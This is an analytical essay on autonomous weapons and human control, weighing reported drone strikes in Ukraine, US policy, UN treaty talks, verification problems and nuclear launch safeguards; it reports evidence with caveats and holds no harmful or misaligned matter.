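In June 2026, New Scientist reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with nobody controlling them. He was speaking at an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, he said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a chosen part of the front near Bakhmut and switched to what he called "Terminator" mode. In this mode they attacked whatever their software recognised, and the operators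 received no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and reportedly found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* notes that Kokhanovskyy was not present, and Glavcom says there is no video of the attack. The later inspection could show that soldiers had died, but other weapons in use along the front might have killed them. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, so the government has a reason to stay silent even if the story is true. Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax this rule.

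If his account is accurate, the people who planned the test limited it to a small area and a short flight by ten drones. But they hardly restricted the type of target, since he said that everything the drones found there would die. Civilians and Ukraine's own soldiers were safe only if they were outside the area.

The Zaporizhzhia strike is better documented. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had selected its own target. According to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, The Insider's summary of that investigation, Ukrainian officials and experts say operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station. Software trained to recognise propane tanks then chose the target during the last part of the flight. The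 drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

Investigators found no antennas for remote control in the drone's wreckage, and they say they read unencrypted data that showed which kinds of object the software would attack. About five other drones flew with this one and none of them gave off radio signals, according to Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία*. The Insider mentions small Nvidia computers found in the wreckage of other Russian drones, while IBTimes Australia says they were in debris from this attack as well.

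Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the hardware showed its Jetson Orin, a commercial module that costs a few hundred dollars. The photographs don't show what the software did on 6 July, so the claim that the drone chose its own target rests on the Ukrainian side's analysis, which is detailed and plausible. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) treats both this case and the Bakhmut test as established fact, but the evidence isn't strong enough for that, especially for Bakhmut.

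If the Ukrainian analysis is right, people limited the Zaporizhzhia drone to one place and one kind of object. They had also decided to attack a petrol station in a city. A pilot with a video link might have steered the drone round the building, but would still have flown it into propane tanks near the same bystanders.

Both cases took place during a full-scale war, so they are evidence about whether armies will use weapons that nobody can stop after launch, but not about whether such weapons would start a war between states at peace.

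### Whether meaningful control is a usable standard

Diplomats like the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because it is vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini say its "constructive ambiguity" helps states with different aims keep negotiating. Holland Michel objects to this vagueness.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, offers a more precise definition of control that doesn't mention a veto. A commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, giving a certain order would bring it about and it would not happen without that order. By this definition, a commander who sends drones into an empty desert to destroy launchers can control what they destroy without being able to call them back. In the border hills, the same order might destroy a launcher one night and a truck of road workers the next, so the commander doesn't control which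 one it destroys.

Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that commanders also need to know which situations are relevantly similar. They often can't know this in a cluttered place where the enemy is trying to surprise them. Susanne Burri, another philosopher, argues that a conscientious commander would then not use the weapon. Her answer makes clear whom to blame when a commander is reckless, but it helps less when a commander had good reason to trust the drones and they failed in a way nobody expected.

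Castellanos-Jankiewicz considers human control of a jammed drone an illusion. International law treats each attack as the result of a distinct human decision, but he argues that the operators in Zaporizhzhia chose only a category of target, not a victim. His description is fair for a drone that hunts anything it recognises for nine hours. It seems too strong for a drone with a narrow target list and an hour's fuel, because the people who set those limits still determine much of what it can do.

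Under a graded standard, an inspector can check whether a weapon waits for approval before attacking, whether its timer works and whether it turns back at a boundary, without anyone having to decide whether control is meaningful in general. But the levels don't measure how well people use their control. Software that proposes a target and waits for approval counts as level 3 even if the operator approves every target. Boulanin and colleagues describe weapons used this way as autonomous ones "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

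Testers could measure this kind of control too. Before a series of trial flights, a commander could write down what the drones will attack and where. A commander who correctly predicts 95 of 100 attacks has more control than one who predicts 60. Testers could also include false targets in an exercise and count how many the operators reject. States would still disagree about the pass mark and about when surroundings are "sufficiently structured" for an exception. But they could settle some of these disagreements with trial results, which is hard to do in an argument about the word "meaningful".

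A high score would not show that a weapon is unlikely to cause a war. Amoroso and Tamburrini built their model on duties to protect civilians, hold individuals responsible and respect human dignity, and they treat arguments about peace as less relevant to what control should involve. They add only in their conclusion that human control would slow attacks to a speed at which people can react, which would help prevent weapons on both sides from starting a war by themselves.

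In the border example, their model would probably have prevented the deaths in the 20-second exchange. Each battery had a crew, so a human would have had to choose or approve it as a target before a drone could attack. The batteries could still have fired at the drones under an officer's supervision, because the drones had nobody aboard. That exception is safe only if the officer can tell a drone from a crewed aircraft, and in 2003 the Patriot crews mistook a Tornado jet with two men aboard for a missile.

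## What the rules require, and what they do about the risk of war

No state has agreed to follow Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Armed forces that use them must still obey international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. The United Nations Charter governs the decision to go to war. It forbids a state to attack another, whatever weapons it uses, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Anything more specific comes from national policies or from talks that have not yet produced a treaty.

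### What the American directive requires

In the border example, a rule requiring a human in the loop would require the operator's approval before the drones attacked the truck. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander could exercise in the morning when choosing the patrol's area, hours and permitted targets. The drones could then attack without further approval. Under the 2023 version of the directive, they would have to complete each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or get further instructions from an operator.

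Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. In an example from the Lieber Institute, a system that shoots down incoming drones during a heavy attack may need less human input at the time than a drone searching for targets in a city.

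The directive relies heavily on reviews. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts, and three must approve them again before forces receive them. The reviewers can reject a weapon, but Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. In Just Security's reading, the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon has never said directly that it has deployed none.

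Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks, and supervised weapons that protect other drones, provided that they fire at equipment rather than people. A rule about firing at radars started the twenty-second exchange, and a drone whose only job was to guard the border patrol by firing at hostile radars might be exempt, although lawyers could dispute whether a radar with a crew counts as equipment.

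The 2023 text may already be out of date. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, but the memorandum doesn't specify which decisions a person must make. It also orders a classified annex, which other governments won't be able to read.

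Congress may put more detail into law. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the same month. The draft would require weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

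Much of this activity followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company whose models the military used on classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. According to NDTV, Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The government's concern, according to the June memorandum, is that a supplier might disable or alter a system that soldiers depend on. Under the memorandum, agencies must make this impossible and end contracts with companies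 that repeatedly violate the policy. The dispute was about reliability and authority rather than the likelihood of war. Anthropic's objection about reliability would weaken as the software improved, whereas Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the risk of war to grow as the weapons improve.

### What governments want from a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". According to the Lieber Institute, they repeatedly argue that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that fixed standards could put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies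 who ignore them, and that commanders, operators and legal advisers remain accountable however the weapon works. Every state can make the second argument, since each has rivals it doesn't trust. That concern is also a reason to want a treaty that binds those rivals, if anyone could check that they were complying.

Russia opposes binding rules too, and has long argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, adds a more self-interested reason, that Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop such weapons.

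Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed China among 40 countries calling for new law on autonomous weapons, but noted that China wanted to restrict only their use. That would let China keep developing and producing them. In a 2022 working paper, China described "unacceptable" weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. The border patrol's drones, with their fifteen-second veto, would probably not meet that description. China has said that it doesn't want regulation to hold back civilian uses of AI, but such a narrow definition also suits a country that is building autonomous weapons.

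States seeking a treaty, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, want to prevent machines from killing without human control or accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. It worries that armies will struggle to obey the rules protecting civilians if they can't predict or limit what a weapon will do, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

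### The November 2026 conference

States brought these positions to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding one. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

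As part of a compromise, the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to draft one by consensus and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports.

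This is more than the previous review conference achieved in 2021. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations then. Governments agreed only to consider proposals over ten days of meetings in 2022. But a state that opposed binding rules this November can still block them in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate it outside the convention. Human Rights Watch points out that governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would have wide support, since 163 states called for negotiations in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect civilians from the armies of its members, and might make the weapons disreputable elsewhere. It would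 do little to reduce the risk of a clash between two powers that had not joined.

### What the experts' text covers

The chair of the expert group issued a text in April 2026 that gives some idea of what an instrument might contain, although the elements that the group later agreed on may differ from it. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes the chair as writing that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for the weapons to comply with international law. The text calls on states to:

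- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control
- make sure that people can adequately anticipate and control the weapons' effects
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its own mission
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time
- confine it to a defined area.

"Context-appropriate" lets the required control vary with the situation, much as "appropriate" does in the American directive. "Control" is more demanding than "judgement", because a commander can think carefully about an attack and still be unable to affect what the weapon does. Elliot Winter, the law lecturer who wrote the JURIST article, thinks the list should also specify how far an operator must be able to intervene in an attack. He would prefer weapons to stay under an operator's direct control throughout.

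Several of these measures would also make accidental escalation less likely, as the strict limits on the border patrol did. But the text is meant to ensure that attacks are lawful. None of the five measures requires anyone to consider how a rival might react, and none concerns a leader's decision to use force.

The policy section of Directive 3000.09 doesn't mention escalation either. But it requires safeguards that match the "potential consequences of an unintended engagement", and a cautious official could count war among those consequences. It also requires operators to follow their rules of engagement, which a government can use to forbid attacks it considers too provocative, but doesn't have to.

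If the operator, the commander and a lawyer all approved an attack on a real rocket launcher with no civilians nearby, the attack would pass every test in the experts' list, but the neighbour might still mobilise its army. The convention exists to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, so diplomats are unlikely to use it to settle when states may fight.

### Why a rival can't check who is in control

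A state's rule to protect civilians can do some good even if no other government believes the state follows it. If the state trains its operators to look out for road workers, fewer road workers will die. But a rule can reassure a rival only if the rival believes, before anything has gone wrong, that the state is following it.

Inspectors can verify some arms agreements by counting missile silos, which take a long time to build and show up in satellite photographs. But an inspector looking at a drone such as the Altius from outside can't see the software and orders that determine whether it waits for approval.

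Even inspectors who could read the software would have trouble detecting violations. Suppose a treaty requires human approval for every attack, and a state has secretly removed that requirement from 50 of its 1,000 drones. Inspectors who examined 30 drones at random would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one of the 50. But if the state knew the inspectors were coming, it could reinstall the permitted software before the visit and restore the forbidden version after, and they would find nothing. It couldn't hide 50 surplus missile silos that way. Few states would let foreigners read their targeting software in any case.

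Inspecting a weapon's hardware can rule out human control but can't confirm it. The drone wreckage in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no antennas, which is good evidence that no operator was steering the drone. An antenna would have shown only that an operator could have steered it.

Better records might help after a disputed attack. Each time an operator approved an attack, the drone's owner could save a log and immediately send the rival a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the log. The owner could later release the log, and the rival could check it against the code, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the log. This would stop a government from secretly changing the log, but not from letting software press the approval button.

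Controlling the components is no easier. The V-Bat, a drone by the American company Shield AI, can fly in autonomous swarms. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the specifications of its computer match those of a small commercial module that performs about 100 trillion operations a second. The American export restrictions of 2023 started at 4,800 trillion operations a second, about 48 times as many. A limit low enough to cover the drone's computer would also cover those in many civilian robots, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider such restrictions futile.

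### Soldiers as a brake

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also propose a rule to reduce the risk of war itself. Armies should not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence alongside them, in mixed teams or in separate units fighting in the same area. Governments should not form combat units made up entirely of machines, and manufacturers should not design weapons for battlefields with no friendly humans on them. A leader who has to risk soldiers' lives has more reason to hesitate before using force. A rival could also check compliance with this rule more easily than it could check the weapons' software, since soldiers in the field are visible.

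The proposal uses those soldiers' lives to restrain their own government. If four drones could guard the border just as well alone, a soldier who dies beside them has died to keep war politically difficult. Strawser's principle, that commanders shouldn't impose dangers the mission doesn't require, seems to rule this out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also suggest that soldiers' presence can show a commitment to the laws of war and make an occupation more humane. This is a good reason to send people into an occupied town, where they can talk to residents and report crimes, but a poor reason to station them on an empty hillside.

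Soldiers can also make a crisis more dangerous once it has begun, because their deaths give leaders more reason to retaliate than lost drones do, as in Lin-Greenberg's wargames. Suppose a leader who can send drones alone does so in ten crises, each with a 2% chance of becoming a war. The expected number of wars is 0.2. If the presence of soldiers triples the chance to 6%, the rule reduces the expected number only if it leads the leader to intervene in three or fewer of those crises. Nobody knows whether real leaders would become that much more cautious.

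A leader might also meet a requirement for human presence by stationing a token platoon ten kilometres behind the drones. Diplomats would then have to argue about what makes human presence "meaningful", as they already do about human control.

### Telling rivals and voters

Disclosure could provide some of the same restraint without endangering anyone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to disclose broadly what their autonomous weapons can do and where they are deployed, publish detailed reports on the results, and admit independent observers to command centres. Public reports can influence the decision to use force, because voters and legislators can object only to operations they know about. The observers would partly replace the soldiers who would have witnessed the fighting had machines not taken their place.

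Disclosure affects how a rival interprets events. A neighbour told in advance that four short-range drones will patrol the border until Friday has less reason to mistake them for the start of an invasion. But a government planning an invasion could send the same notice. Although the neighbour can count the drones and see when they leave, it can't check their orders or whether a human approves their attacks. An enemy could also use an accurate notice to target the drones, so governments will probably disclose least when they most expect a war.

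### Hotlines and rules for encounters

A hotline can influence how the rival responds and, later, how the first state responds to its own losses. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In the border example, the first state's leader could call within minutes of the strike on the truck to say that the drone had fired by mistake and the other drones were returning to base. But the neighbour can decline the call, as China's defence minister did with one from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The leader may also not yet know why the drone fired, and if a hurried explanation turns out to be wrong, the neighbour will be less inclined to believe the next one.

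An incidents agreement would settle in advance how weapons should behave when they meet. The American and Soviet navies signed one in 1972. It banned mock attacks on each other's ships, and officers from the two sides met every year to review complaints. A version for autonomous systems could require drones to keep a minimum distance from one another, to broadcast that nobody is aboard, and never to treat a radar lock by itself as an attack. Such an agreement would shape the limits that commanders set, and through them each engagement. The rule about radar locks would have prevented the twenty-second exchange, and software would probably follow it more consistently than a frightened crew.

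However, a neighbouring state that knows the drones will hold their fire can prepare its first shot without hurrying. Commanders will therefore be most tempted to drop the rule when they fear an attack, which is when the rule matters most. CNAS raised a similar doubt about such rules after its South China Sea exercise.

Two states can also agree on a strip of land or sea that neither side's drones may enter. This limits where commanders may send weapons. If the ban covers every uncrewed aircraft, it also avoids most of the verification problem, because a radar operator who sees a drone inside the strip doesn't need to know who or what controls it. In 2018 North and South Korea agreed to keep drones at least 10 to 15 kilometres from the line that divides them, depending on the sector. When North Korean drones flew into the South in December 2022, South Korea easily established that they had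 crossed the line but couldn't make the North comply. The agreement fell apart in November 2023 after the North launched a spy satellite.

States find it harder to agree on such a zone in disputed hills, because each may feel that staying out means giving up its claim. Each may also suspect that the other will send infantry into the zone once the drones have gone.

### Keeping nuclear launch with people

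The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. As Liang describes the draft, this is the only provision that deals directly with the most extreme level of escalation. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A ban like this affects a leader's decision to use force and the response to an attack, but only once a crisis has become extremely dangerous, and it wouldn't affect the drones on the border.

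The person who decides may still depend on a machine for the facts. If software reports fifty incoming missiles and the president has ten minutes to decide, approving retaliation could be as nominal as approving one of Lavender's targets. The Senate draft also allows AI to help choose targets for nuclear weapons, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. A stricter law might require confirmation from two unrelated kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, before anyone could order a launch in response to a warning, but this would take time that the president might not have.

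Rivals could not verify each other's compliance with a ban on letting computers decide to launch nuclear weapons, because a launch computer is even better hidden than a drone's software. But verification matters less for nuclear launch than for drones on a border. A state that lets a computer decide risks destroying itself over its own false alarm, so it has a strong reason to keep a person in charge even if it suspects that its rival has not.
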